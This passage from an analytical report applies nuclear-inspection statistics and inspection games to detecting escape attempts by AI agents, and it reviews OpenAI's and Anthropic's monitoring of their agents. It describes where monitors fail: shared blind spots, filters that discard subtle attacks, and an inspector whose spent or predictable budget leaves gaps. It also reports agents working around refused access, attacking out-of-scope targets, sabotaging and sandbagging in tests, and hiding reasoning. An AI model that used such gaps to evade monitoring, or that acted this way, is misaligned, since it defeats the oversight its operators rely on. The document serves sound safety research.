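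The same is true of repeated escape attempts. Suppose there is a 30% probability that every attempt shares one blind spot, so that nobody will recognise any of them, for instance because no monitor covers that type of run. Suppose also that without such a blind spot, people have an independent 50% chance of noticing each attempt. The chance that they notice at least one of k attempts is then

P(at least one) = 0.7 × (1 − 0.5^k)

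The chance of noticing a single attempt is 35%. A company might measure this correctly but assume that misses are independent, and so calculate the chance of noticing at least one of k attempts as 1 − 0.65^k. The table compares this estimate with the actual chance.

| Number of attempts | If misses were independent | With the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 88% | 68% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 69.9% |
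| 20 | 99.98% | 70% |

The chance of detecting the agent can never exceed 70%, however many attempts it makes. The company would believe it was almost certain to detect the agent if it made ten attempts, but there would be a 30% chance that nobody noticed any of them.

The shared blind spot makes finding nothing weaker evidence that an agent has made no attempts. Suppose a company's staff think it equally likely that an agent has made ten attempts or none, and then notice nothing. Bayes' rule would cut the probability of ten attempts from 50% to about 1% if misses were independent, but only to about 23% with the shared blind spot.

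More attempts, more reviewers of the same kind and more hours of reading do not raise the 70% ceiling, but a different kind of check can. If a second method also has a 30% chance of a blind spot, independent of the first method's, there would be a 9% chance that both have one, and the ceiling would rise to 91%. Inspectors can also estimate a systematic error by measuring reference samples whose true values they know. Staged attacks can similarly reveal a monitoring system's blind spots, but only those that testers think to test for.

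### An opponent who chooses

A country that diverts nuclear material chooses which containers to take it from, and a misaligned AI system might likewise choose when to misbehave. Random selection removes much of this advantage. If every record is equally likely to be sampled and nobody can predict which ones will be, no record is a safer place to hide an attempt than any other, and the formulas hold wherever the attempts are. Reading every fifth record gives the same coverage as a random sample of one in five, but it protects only against an opponent who doesn't know the rule.

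Spreading a diversion across several groups of items to stay below each group's threshold does not help the diverter, as the 1982 manual shows. Inspectors set the sample for each group as if all 1,500 kg were missing from that group alone, in which case the diverter's chance of escaping would be β. If the diverter takes only a fraction w of the total from a group, the chance of escaping there is β^w. The chance of escaping everywhere is the product of these terms, which is β because the fractions add up to 1. In the manual's example, inspectors check 994 of 67,730 items at a plant with seven groups. Three different ways of splitting the theft each leave the diverter with a 4% to 5% chance of escaping.

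The result depends on inspectors sampling every group. If they leave one out, the diverter can take everything from that group. An AI company therefore has a reason to read at least some transcripts from every kind of deployment, including those that seem harmless.

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what someone else decides, models the opponent's choice directly. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir trace this work to arms control problems in the 1960s. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) considers an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over a fixed period or a series of events.

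The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The violator can act once and will see whether the inspector has already used the inspection. An inspection in the right period always catches the violation. The violator's payoff is 1 for a successful violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for legal behaviour. The inspector's payoffs are the negatives of these. The table shows the violator's expected payoff for each combination of choices in the first period.

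| | Violator waits | Violator acts now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects now | 1, by acting safely in the second period | −1 |
| Inspector saves the inspection | 0, because an inspection is now certain | 1 |

If the inspector always inspects first, the violator waits and gets 1. If the inspector always saves the inspection, the violator acts at once and gets 1. The inspector can do better only by being unpredictable. Let p be the chance of inspecting in the first period. Waiting is worth p to the violator, and acting now is worth (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. The inspector's best choice makes the two equal, which gives p = 1/3 and leaves the violator with an expected gain of 1/3. An early inspection is less likely than a late one because using up the inspection early leaves the violator free afterwards. A safety team that used its whole monthly reading budget in the first week would have the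 same problem if an agent could find out that the budget was spent.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended this to a violator who can act several times for different rewards. The inspector's best plan turns out to depend only on how many periods and inspections are left. The inspector can therefore follow it without knowing how many violations have already gone unnoticed, and an AI company would not know this either.

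A clever opponent changes the number of items to sample surprisingly little. The 1982 manual recalculated the fuel plant example using game theory, with a diverter who picks the best items to falsify, and the sample from the 12,000 containers rose from 470 to 479.

### When inspection deters

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes an inspector who wants to deter illegal activity and, if that fails, to detect it as surely and as soon as possible. *Timely inspection and deterrence* states that deterrence requires the violator to expect to gain less from breaking the rules than from keeping them.

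Suppose a violator gains g by succeeding and loses L when caught, while legal behaviour is worth 0. If d is the chance of detection, violating is worth (1 − d) × g − d × L on average. This is below 0 when

d > g / (g + L)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the inspector needs a detection chance above 20%. If reviewers recognise only half of the attempts they read, they must read more than 40% of the records to reach it. With a gain of 100 and the same loss, the inspector would need a detection chance above 96%.

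Inspections can deter a violator only if the violator knows about them. Avenhaus and his co-authors discuss "inspector leadership", in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. In von Stengel's analysis, this commitment makes the violator act legally as long as the inspector has inspections left, even though the inspection probabilities are the same as they would be without it. An organisation can therefore publish how much it inspects and keep secret only which records it will pick. Publishing a rate too low to deter anyone could backfire.

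It is much less clear what would deter an AI system. The condition assumes that keeping the rules is worth 0, but an AI system might expect its operators to retrain or replace it however well it behaves. If it expects to lose 2 even when it keeps the rules, the required detection chance in the first example rises from 20% to 60%. If it expects to lose the full 4 even when it keeps the rules, being caught leaves it no worse off, and no amount of monitoring will deter it.

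An agent may also not weigh penalties at all. If it crosses a limit because that is the quickest way to finish its task, it may never consider whether anyone will notice. Catching it would still help its operators, who could then correct the model or tighten its limits, but they should not count on monitoring to reduce the number of attempts. Even for countries, the IAEA describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable".

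### How far the comparison holds

Nuclear inspectors start with the country's declared list of its material, so they know how many items there are and what each should contain. They also have a check that doesn't depend on picking the right container. At the end of each period, they compare the amount of material that should be in the plant, according to the accounts, with the amount that is there, and call the difference "material unaccounted for".

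An escape attempt removes nothing that would leave such a gap, and no one declares how many attempts to expect. A company could find missing logs by comparing the computing time its agents used with the time their transcripts account for, but this would not reveal an attempt recorded in a complete log.

Nuclear declarations have also been incomplete. In the 1990s, inspectors discovered undeclared material and activities at undeclared places in some countries that had accepted full safeguards. Even a very large sample of the declared containers could not have revealed these. *Inspection games in arms control* lists the perceived failures in Iraq and North Korea among the challenges that shaped later work on verification. The IAEA responded by strengthening its ability to check that a country's declaration is complete as well as correct. The equivalent for an AI company is looking for agent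 activity that its monitors never receive, which a random audit of existing transcripts cannot find.

The two fields also differ in what counts as a detection. An empty container that should hold 20 kg is clearly a defect, although someone still has to establish the cause. A reviewer has to interpret a transcript, so s is harder to measure for transcripts than for containers, and probably lower.

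Detection deadlines are also harder to set for AI agents. The IAEA can base its deadlines on the chemistry and engineering needed to make weapon components. Reviewers of an AI agent must notice an escape attempt before it does irreversible damage. That damage may take hours or less, depending on what the agent can access.

A company can still borrow the practice of stating a target and deriving a sampling plan from it. It might aim for a 95% chance of noticing, within a month, any type of misconduct that occurs in at least 1 in 10,000 transcripts. Reviewers who recognised all the misconduct they read would need to read about 30,000 random transcripts a month, and reviewers who recognised half of it would need to read about 60,000. If the staff can read only 1,000 a month, they can use the same calculation to find a target they can meet. They would have a 95% chance of noticing misconduct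 that occurs in at least 1 in 330 transcripts if they recognised all of it, or about 1 in 170 if they recognised half.

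## OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents, and what zero severe alerts means

OpenAI checks its internal coding agents with a monitor that reads almost all of their transcripts, rather than relying on random samples. People see only the transcripts it flags. OpenAI described this system in March 2026, after running it for five months. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that no real conversation had triggered the highest level of alert in that time.

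### How the monitor works and what it found

The coding agents can access some of OpenAI's own systems, read the code behind its safeguards and, in some cases, try to change those safeguards. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time. It read the full transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it categorised any suspicious behaviour, rated its severity and alerted staff, who investigated.

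The unmonitored traffic, under 0.1% of the total, came mostly from custom or local setups. That figure covers only coding work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company did not monitor all of its tool-using research runs until it expanded monitoring in August 2026.

Over the five months, the monitor read tens of millions of transcripts and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system. That is about 45 a week, few enough for people to review them all. Even if every alert were a false alarm and the monitor had read only 20 million transcripts, its false-positive rate at this severity would be 0.005%. A threshold that strict usually causes a monitor to miss more misconduct, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often this happened in real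 traffic.

Most of the misconduct OpenAI described involved agents trying too hard to finish a task. In one case, an agent that had been refused access tried several ways around the restriction before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this behavior. After it reworded them, similar incidents became rarer but did not stop. The company reported no evidence that its agents had motives beyond their tasks, such as self-preservation.

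The highest alert level is meant for rare, more serious behaviour, such as coherent scheming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), released with a much more capable model, defines a similar scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 applies only if the monitor classifies the behaviour as part of a broader misaligned plan.

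On this scale, an agent that tried to leave its test environment could easily receive a 3, because its transcript might show the attempt but not a plan behind it. So even with zero alerts at the top level, some escape attempts could be among the moderate alerts, where reviewers attributed them to overeagerness.

OpenAI had earlier reported that real traffic had never triggered the monitor's top alert level. By September, it reported instead that every top-level alert had been a false positive or part of a test. The newer claim depends on someone having correctly judged which alerts were false positives.

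Alert counts also depend heavily on what a company asks its monitor to look for. For the September release, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had two models redo the last step of each, with another AI model simulating the results of their actions. The monitor rated 0.135% of the older model's attempts at level 3 or above, at least 27 times the rate of moderate alerts in the March results. This comparison does not show that misconduct had become more common, because OpenAI had increased the number of misconduct categories from 6 to 11, and the tasks, models and severity levels may not match closely.

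### What a zero can rule out

Suppose that agents make an average of λ (lambda) escape attempts every five months, and that each attempt has an independent chance r of producing a top-level alert. The average number of alerts is then λ × r. For rare, independent events, the chance of seeing none at all is

P(no alerts) = e^(−λ × r)

This chance falls to 5% when λ × r is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. If the average were above 3/r, there would be at least one alert more than 95% of the time, so seeing no alerts rules out averages above 3/r with 95% confidence.

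Statisticians call this the rule of three. Its more familiar form is that if an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The earlier figure of 1 in 2,900 came from applying this rule to 8,600 coding sessions.

Even with a perfect monitor, zero alerts would be consistent with an average of 3 attempts per five months, because agents with that average might happen to make none. To estimate how many attempts could actually have occurred in those five months, we can use the chance that the monitor misses all of N attempts, (1 − r)^N. The table gives the largest N for which this chance is at least 5%.

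| Chance r that an attempt triggers a top-level alert | Highest average consistent with zero alerts | Most attempts that could have occurred in those five months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 10% | 30 | 28 |
| 1% | 300 | 298 |

Here r is lower than the monitor's ordinary catch rate, because an attempt counts only if it gets through every stage up to the highest severity rating. If the monitor flags 90% of escape attempts but gives only a tenth of those the highest rating, r is 9%, and zero severe alerts is consistent with an average of about 33 attempts. If the monitor misses a whole class of attempts, r is 0 for that class, and zero severe alerts puts no limit on their number.

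Reading more transcripts lowers the maximum rate per transcript. With 20 million transcripts and a perfect monitor, the rate could be at most about 1 in 6.7 million. If r is 10%, it could be as high as 1 in 670,000. OpenAI's simulation was much smaller. Neither model received a level 4 rating in 54,218 tasks, but such ratings could still occur in up to 1 task in 18,000, or about 550 in every 10 million.

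OpenAI can't assume that r is close to 1. Its monitor scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but Tarre notes that OpenAI considered this easier than monitoring real work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states the goal of making future models so well aligned that they never trigger its monitoring safeguards. A monitor that could not recognise misconduct would also never be triggered, so OpenAI would need other evidence of the monitor's catch rate to know that it had reached this goal.

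Tests of GPT-6 Astra also show that zero incidents in one setting can reveal little about others. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut. Astra never tried to use it, but OpenAI warned that this did not establish that the model would respect every limit in real use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own simulated hacking exercises. In one version, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

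### Employee reports as a check on the monitor

OpenAI also had evidence from its employees, who can report odd behaviour by agents. The monitor had flagged every conversation they reported. It had found further cases that OpenAI thought would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so it was clearly more useful than waiting for reports.

Capture-recapture estimation, which biologists use to count animals, compares two incomplete lists in this way. Suppose biologists catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 80 fish and find that 20 have marks. Since a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish, so the lake holds about 400.

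For misconduct by agents, let M be the number of real cases that the monitor flags, E the number that employees report, and B the number on both lists. Then

Monitor's catch rate ≈ B / E

Total number of cases ≈ M × E / B

If the monitor flagged everything that employees reported, B equals E and the estimated catch rate is 100%. The uncertainty in that estimate depends on the number of reports. By the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10% after 30 reports without a miss, or about 1% after 300.

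The method works only if being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. Employees and monitors both find blatant misconduct more easily, which breaks this condition. The hypothetical example below has 100 cases of actual misconduct.

| | Blatant | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Cases the monitor flags | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Cases employees report | 10 | 0 | 10 |
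| Cases on both lists | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The monitor flags all 10 reported cases, so its estimated catch rate is 100% and the estimated total is 40. But it has missed 60 cases, so its real catch rate is 40%. More reports would not fix this as long as employees reported only blatant cases. Estimating blatant and subtle cases separately would not help either, because there are no reports of subtle cases to compare with the monitor's list. GovAI likewise objects to OpenAI's claim because the result reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

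The lists can also depend on each other in less visible ways. If a company uses past employee reports to improve its monitor, the monitor will do well on similar reports later. If employees hear about the monitor's alerts, they may start looking for the same kinds of behavior.

People who read randomly chosen transcripts would be a better second detector, because random selection doesn't favour blatant cases. They could still miss subtle misconduct, so the lists would not be fully independent. Random reading also seldom finds rare events, so this check would work only for common misconduct.

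### Choosing a model to do the monitoring

OpenAI used one of its most capable models as the monitor. A model this capable is more likely than a weaker trusted model to interpret the agents' behavior correctly, but it is also more likely to share their faults.

Some faults would matter more in a monitor than others. A researcher at OpenAI defended using its strongest models partly by arguing that the main problem OpenAI sees is an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to. A monitor with the same obsession might work hard at finding misconduct, but it might also produce convincing verdicts without reading carefully. OpenAI's system card attributes much misconduct in coding to agents that treat anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. A monitor that does the same could approve the actions it is supposed to flag.

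Suppose a weak trusted monitor catches 60% of escape attempts. A strong one catches 90%, but has a 20% chance of sharing the agent's fault, in which case it catches none. The strong monitor is better for a single attempt, with a 72% chance of catching it. Over ten attempts, its chance of catching at least one rises only to 80%, because more attempts don't help if it shares the fault. The weak monitor is almost certain to catch at least one of the ten if its misses are independent.

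That independence is doubtful, since the weak monitor will miss every attempt of a kind that is beyond its ability to detect. Using both monitors raises the chance of catching a single attempt to about 89% if their other misses are independent, but it also adds their false alarms together. The same researcher said that OpenAI runs several different monitors, including older models, on each transcript.

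In its September tests of Astra, OpenAI often used the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor. But an older model is not necessarily better behaved. When the two models met a warning or a barrier during office tasks, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The argument for a weaker monitor is that it probably can't scheme or coordinate secretly with the agent, so a company has to test for those abilities directly rather than infer them from the model's age.

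### Monitoring runs that last for days

The March system reviewed a session only after it had ended. If an agent works for three days and attempts to escape in the first hour, a review 30 minutes after the session ends comes about 72 hours after the attempt.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access to it. Many existing safeguards judged one action at a time, but in a long run, each action can look acceptable even though the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

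OpenAI then built a monitor that follows the whole sequence while the agent is still working. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the agent continue. This shortens the detection lag, but the user may want the task finished and so have a reason to treat the alert as a false alarm.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations where the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This test has the same weakness as the employee reports, because it includes only situations where somebody had already noticed misconduct. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to such incidents.

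The company also reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. By the rule of three, this can only rule out an average of more than 3/r serious attempts in a period of that length at the same level of use.

A monitor can follow a sequence of actions only if those actions are linked. When OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra in September, some API requests arrived without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks these requests, but it can't join them into a complete transcript or pause the work automatically.

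### When the agent's reasoning is harder to read

An agent's actions often fit more than one explanation. For example, an agent that does badly on a safety test may lack the ability or may be failing on purpose, and its written reasoning may be the only evidence that shows which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. A monitor that relies on written reasoning will become less effective if models write less of it down or learn to control what they write.

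OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra tended to write shorter reasoning that left out incriminating details, and sometimes it wrote almost none. It could also do more without written reasoning. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute with no written reasoning, Astra had a 50% success rate on mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol had the same rate on problems that would take 3.6 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

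OpenAI also tested whether models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lowercase. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide things in it.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, monitors that saw only its reasoning missed more sabotage than they had with Sol. Monitors that also saw its actions did much better, and a sensitive monitor that saw the full transcript missed almost nothing. But OpenAI's production system sometimes gave these cases too low a priority to page the security team. From tests in which Astra deliberately performed badly, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

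OpenAI stressed that most of these results came from telling the model to avoid detection, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules in the company's other tests. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Plans that require the model to write out its reasoning should therefore remain visible, but fewer plans now require this.

Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra uses a method called recurrent depth, or looped transformers, which saves computing power but leaves some of the model's reasoning unwritten. Outside experts were suspicious of the design for this reason. OpenAI was "quite confident" that changes in the model's architecture did not explain its greater control over its written reasoning, but this does not fully answer the experts' worry about reasoning that the model never writes. OpenAI also found that control over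 written reasoning had risen together with the ability to work without it. It warned that if future models showed a similar decline, it would probably soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misconduct.

Harder-to-read reasoning also makes it difficult to compare models by counting alerts. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 ratings at level 3 or above and Sol received 73. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra behaves better, but it identified misconduct by judging the models' written reasoning. If the monitor caught slightly less than half as large a share of Astra's misconduct as of Sol's, the two models could have misbehaved equally often. Astra's better record in tests of how it responds to barriers suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. The same problem applies to a count of zero. If r fell from 50% to 25% from one model to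 the next, five months without a top-level alert would be consistent with an average of up to 12 attempts instead of 6.

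## Anthropic's monitoring pipeline: from all traffic to about fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic, like OpenAI, uses AI models to read its coding agents' transcripts after the agents finish. It also screens actions before the agents carry them out. It discusses both kinds of monitoring in its *Risk Report* series, which it plans to publish every three to six months. The first two reports came out in February and August 2026. In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models and disclosed that another of its safety systems had failed to record any flags from a large body of conversations for eleven months.

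### Which activity Anthropic monitors

The February report lists several internal checks. Staff may notice odd behaviour during ordinary work, an automated monitor reads transcripts from Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), and other checks cover proposed code changes and computer security.

Anthropic's screening system handles far more decisions than people could. In August 2026, it screened every action that agents took on the company's main internal platform, according to Anthropic figures in Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, which is at least 21,000 actions, or about 4,800 a week.

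If an agent tried to get outside its limits and the system stopped it, the evidence would be among these blocked actions. Most of them were probably mundane, such as an agent trying a command it had no permission to use, and some were probably harmless actions blocked by mistake, but someone would have to examine them to find out.

Anthropic first used offline monitoring on coding agents. By 31 August 2026, it had extended the monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its most advanced models, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

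The main gap Anthropic acknowledged was in monitoring evaluations (tests of its models), especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its models' breaches of three organisations, which it disclosed in July, happened during evaluations of this kind, which it monitored much less closely than its everyday coding work.

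Anthropic has since added a real-time classifier to its own test environments. This automated system sorts actions into categories. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic uses a modified version of the pipeline during training, designed not to give models an incentive to evade it. If training penalised only the actions a monitor caught, a model might learn to avoid getting caught rather than to respect its limits.

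The table summarises what is known about the monitoring of Anthropic's agents.

| Stage | Figure or coverage |
|---|---|
| Agents at work on the main internal platform | about 30,000 at any one time in August 2026 |
| Screening before an action | every action on that platform, with more than a billion decisions in August 2026 |
| Blocked actions | about 1 in 47,000 decisions |
| Offline monitoring of internal use | coding agents, then most other agents by 31 August 2026 |
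| Offline review of evaluations | generally a sample, until the summer of 2026 |
| Human safety review | under 0.01% of agent activity, as Pistillo and colleagues estimate |
| Human reviewers' success in recognising attempts | not published |

### What a limit of fifty transcripts a week implies

This section assumes that human reviewers read fifty transcripts a week, in line with the tens of cases a week in the composite company described earlier. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents produced three transcripts a day, there would be 630,000 a week, and reviewers would read about 0.008% of them. This is consistent with Pistillo and colleagues' estimate.

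The share of flagged transcripts that people see depends on the monitor's flag rate, which is the share of all transcripts it flags, rightly or wrongly. The table applies three invented flag rates to those 630,000 transcripts.

| Flag rate | Flags per week | Share of flags that people see | Share that must be filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,300 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 0.1% | 630 | 8% | 92% |
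| 0.01% | 63 | 79% | 21% |

Unless the monitor flags very few transcripts, a second stage has to discard most of the flags before people review them. If a more capable model does this, the first stage can use little enough compute to run on every transcript.

Anthropic used this design when it searched old records for breaches. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first stage that checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them (1.9%) to Claude for closer review. At fifty a week, people would have needed about 3,500 years to read that many, so the outcome of the search depended largely on Claude's judgement.

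### How later filters lose real attacks

Suppose testers plant 100 staged attacks. The monitor flags 90 of them, but the second stage wrongly discards half of those as false alarms, so 45 reach human reviewers. If the reviewers recognise 80% of those, they notice 36.

The company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of staged attacks, even though fewer than half reach a person. The difference also matters for repeated attempts. With two independent attempts, the chance that at least one reaches a reviewer is 99% if each has a 90% chance of doing so, but only about 70% if each has a 45% chance.

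A filter can discard half of the real attempts and still appear to work very well. Suppose that two of the flags in the week with 6,300 were real attempts, and that the filter kept 50 flags, including one of the two. Of the 6,250 flags it discarded, only one was a mistake, so about 99.98% of its discards were correct. A company that judged the filter by that rate, or by how much reading it saved, would probably be satisfied.

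The attacks that the filter discards will probably be the subtler ones, because a model prompted to remove false alarms will often discard a transcript that could have an innocent explanation. A company that tests the filter only with blatant attacks would therefore underestimate how many subtle ones it discards.

Companies can measure how often attacks are lost before human review by staging some and counting how many reach a person. GovAI asks companies to publish this number. Neither the filter nor the reviewers should be given information about which transcripts are staged.

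Human reviewers can also dismiss correct flags. Anthropic's automated systems check its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains its models, for flaws that would let a model cheat, and a person has to judge each flagged environment. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. Anthropic later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

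These flags concerned training tasks rather than escape attempts, but they show that a correct alarm can reach a person and still have no effect. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses an escape attempt, the mistake may also be harder to catch. Engineers can rerun a training task to see whether a model can cheat on it, but an agent's behaviour might not recur.

Published catch rates also depend on how a company decides which cases are real. In a newer Anthropic system, Claude assesses each customer conversation immediately after responding. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, on Claude Fable 5, this system found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

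These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, so they leave out any harmful conversations that both miss. For example, if the expensive classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations, Claude's true catch rate could be from about 62% to 82%. The system has a false-positive rate of 1%.

The system is meant to detect misuse by customers. It would be a poor way to catch escape attempts, because it would rely on the agent to report itself.

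### Eleven months of unrecorded flags

The August report disclosed a failure that kept flags from reaching a person on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. Classifiers were supposed to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant only for internal use disabled both the blocking and the recording of flags. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on these platforms without this protection.

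No flag could lead to human review, however good the classifiers were. Staff who saw no flags could not tell whether no misuse had occurred or the system had failed to record it.

The absence of flags should have been a warning sign. Even a false-positive rate of one in a million would have produced about 133 flags across 133 million exchanges. Some contractors were also red-teaming, or deliberately trying to get harmful responses to test a model, and their conversations should have triggered at least some flags. A company could detect this kind of failure much sooner by regularly sending a test message that should trigger a flag and checking that the flag arrives.

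Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could later use Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had written during those months for harmful biological content. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* breaks down the flags, and the table shows them at each stage of the search.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Exchanges during the affected period | about 133 million |
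| Transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| Flags left after removing those from Anthropic's own teams | 440 |
| Flags left after also removing red-teaming exercises | 62 |
| Transcripts that people read, including 30 from red-teaming | 92 |
| Cases of clearly concerning misuse | 0 |

People read 92 of the 1,197 flagged transcripts, or about 7.7%. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the failure increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

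This conclusion is plausible, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged any serious misuse and on Anthropic having sorted the flags correctly. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If 35 of the 378 had involved real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have had about a 5% chance of missing them all.

Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job, for instance in red-teaming, at a company that employed its contractors. Anthropic might then have classed that person's conversations as legitimate tests.

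In another security failure on the same platforms, a few contractors gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The access remained open for several weeks, until Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Almost all of the delay was in noticing the problem, so a faster response would have made little difference.

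Both failures involved people misusing AI models. They provide no evidence about how often agents try to escape, and they do not show that Anthropic's monitor for internal agents failed. Sonnet 5's search looked for biological content in messages written by people, so it would not have found escape attempts.

The logging failure shows that a single setting can remove a large amount of activity from review without anyone noticing for almost a year. When Anthropic published its February report, it had not considered the feedback platforms a source of risk. The company now thinks it more likely that it has other, similar problems it does not know about.

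An estimate of the chance of noticing an escape attempt should allow for such faults. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hidden logging fault affects an agent's work. The chance that a staged attack reaches a person in the earlier example then falls from 45% to 40.5%. As with any shared blind spot, the chance that at least one attempt reaches a person can't exceed 90%, however many attempts the same agent makes.

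Keeping the old transcripts made Anthropic's later search possible, but by then any harm could already have occurred.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". In August, it rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". It attributed the increase to recent disclosures about how AI models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The Next Web reports that senior staff disagreed about the change.

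Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues, partly on the basis of monitoring, that the model is unlikely to have consistent dangerous goals. Many people had used the company's earlier models, including for important work, and Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs if those models had consistently pursued such goals. The report extends this reasoning to Opus 4.6 because it was similar to its predecessor.

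The strength of this argument depends on the chance that somebody would notice a failed attempt. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having dangerous goals, and a model with such goals would have made three failed attempts. If each attempt had an independent 45% chance of being noticed, finding none would reduce the probability of dangerous goals to about 1.8%. If that chance were 5%, the probability would fall only to 8.7%.

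A misaligned model might also avoid doing anything suspicious until it was confident of success. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but thinks it very unlikely that a model at the time could have developed such a strategy without earlier failures revealing the risk. This reasoning again relies on the hope that early failures will serve as warnings.

Anthropic also argues that Opus 4.6 would have found it very difficult to do something ambitious without the monitors catching it, because it had only a limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down or to carry out complicated long-term plans. Anthropic later found that some of its training runs had accidentally trained models on their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It has since added technical protections to make this less likely.

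The August report says it is "likely" that safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that the company already knows about, or that appears only in certain contexts. For unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, the report says this is only "somewhat likely". One possible reason is that a model misaligned in this way could also be unreliable as a monitor.

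The report also warns that models may understand how people oversee them better than researchers believe. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that this would reduce confidence that the models cannot exploit gaps in monitoring.

Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the misalignment section, with access to many of the company's internal messages, documents and code. Claude wrote that the "low" rating was defensible and that the arguments might even support a lower one. But it added that those arguments relied heavily on current models' limited ability to evade oversight, and would weaken as models improved.

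Claude also criticised one passage as more reassuring than the evidence justified, and it objected to the complete removal of an incident it considered especially informative. Anthropic accepted these criticisms as fair. Claude pointed out that it had a conflict of interest in reviewing an assessment of Claude models, so its approval is weak evidence. Its criticisms deserve more weight, because a reviewer biased in Anthropic's favour would have less reason to make them.

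### What outside reviewers found

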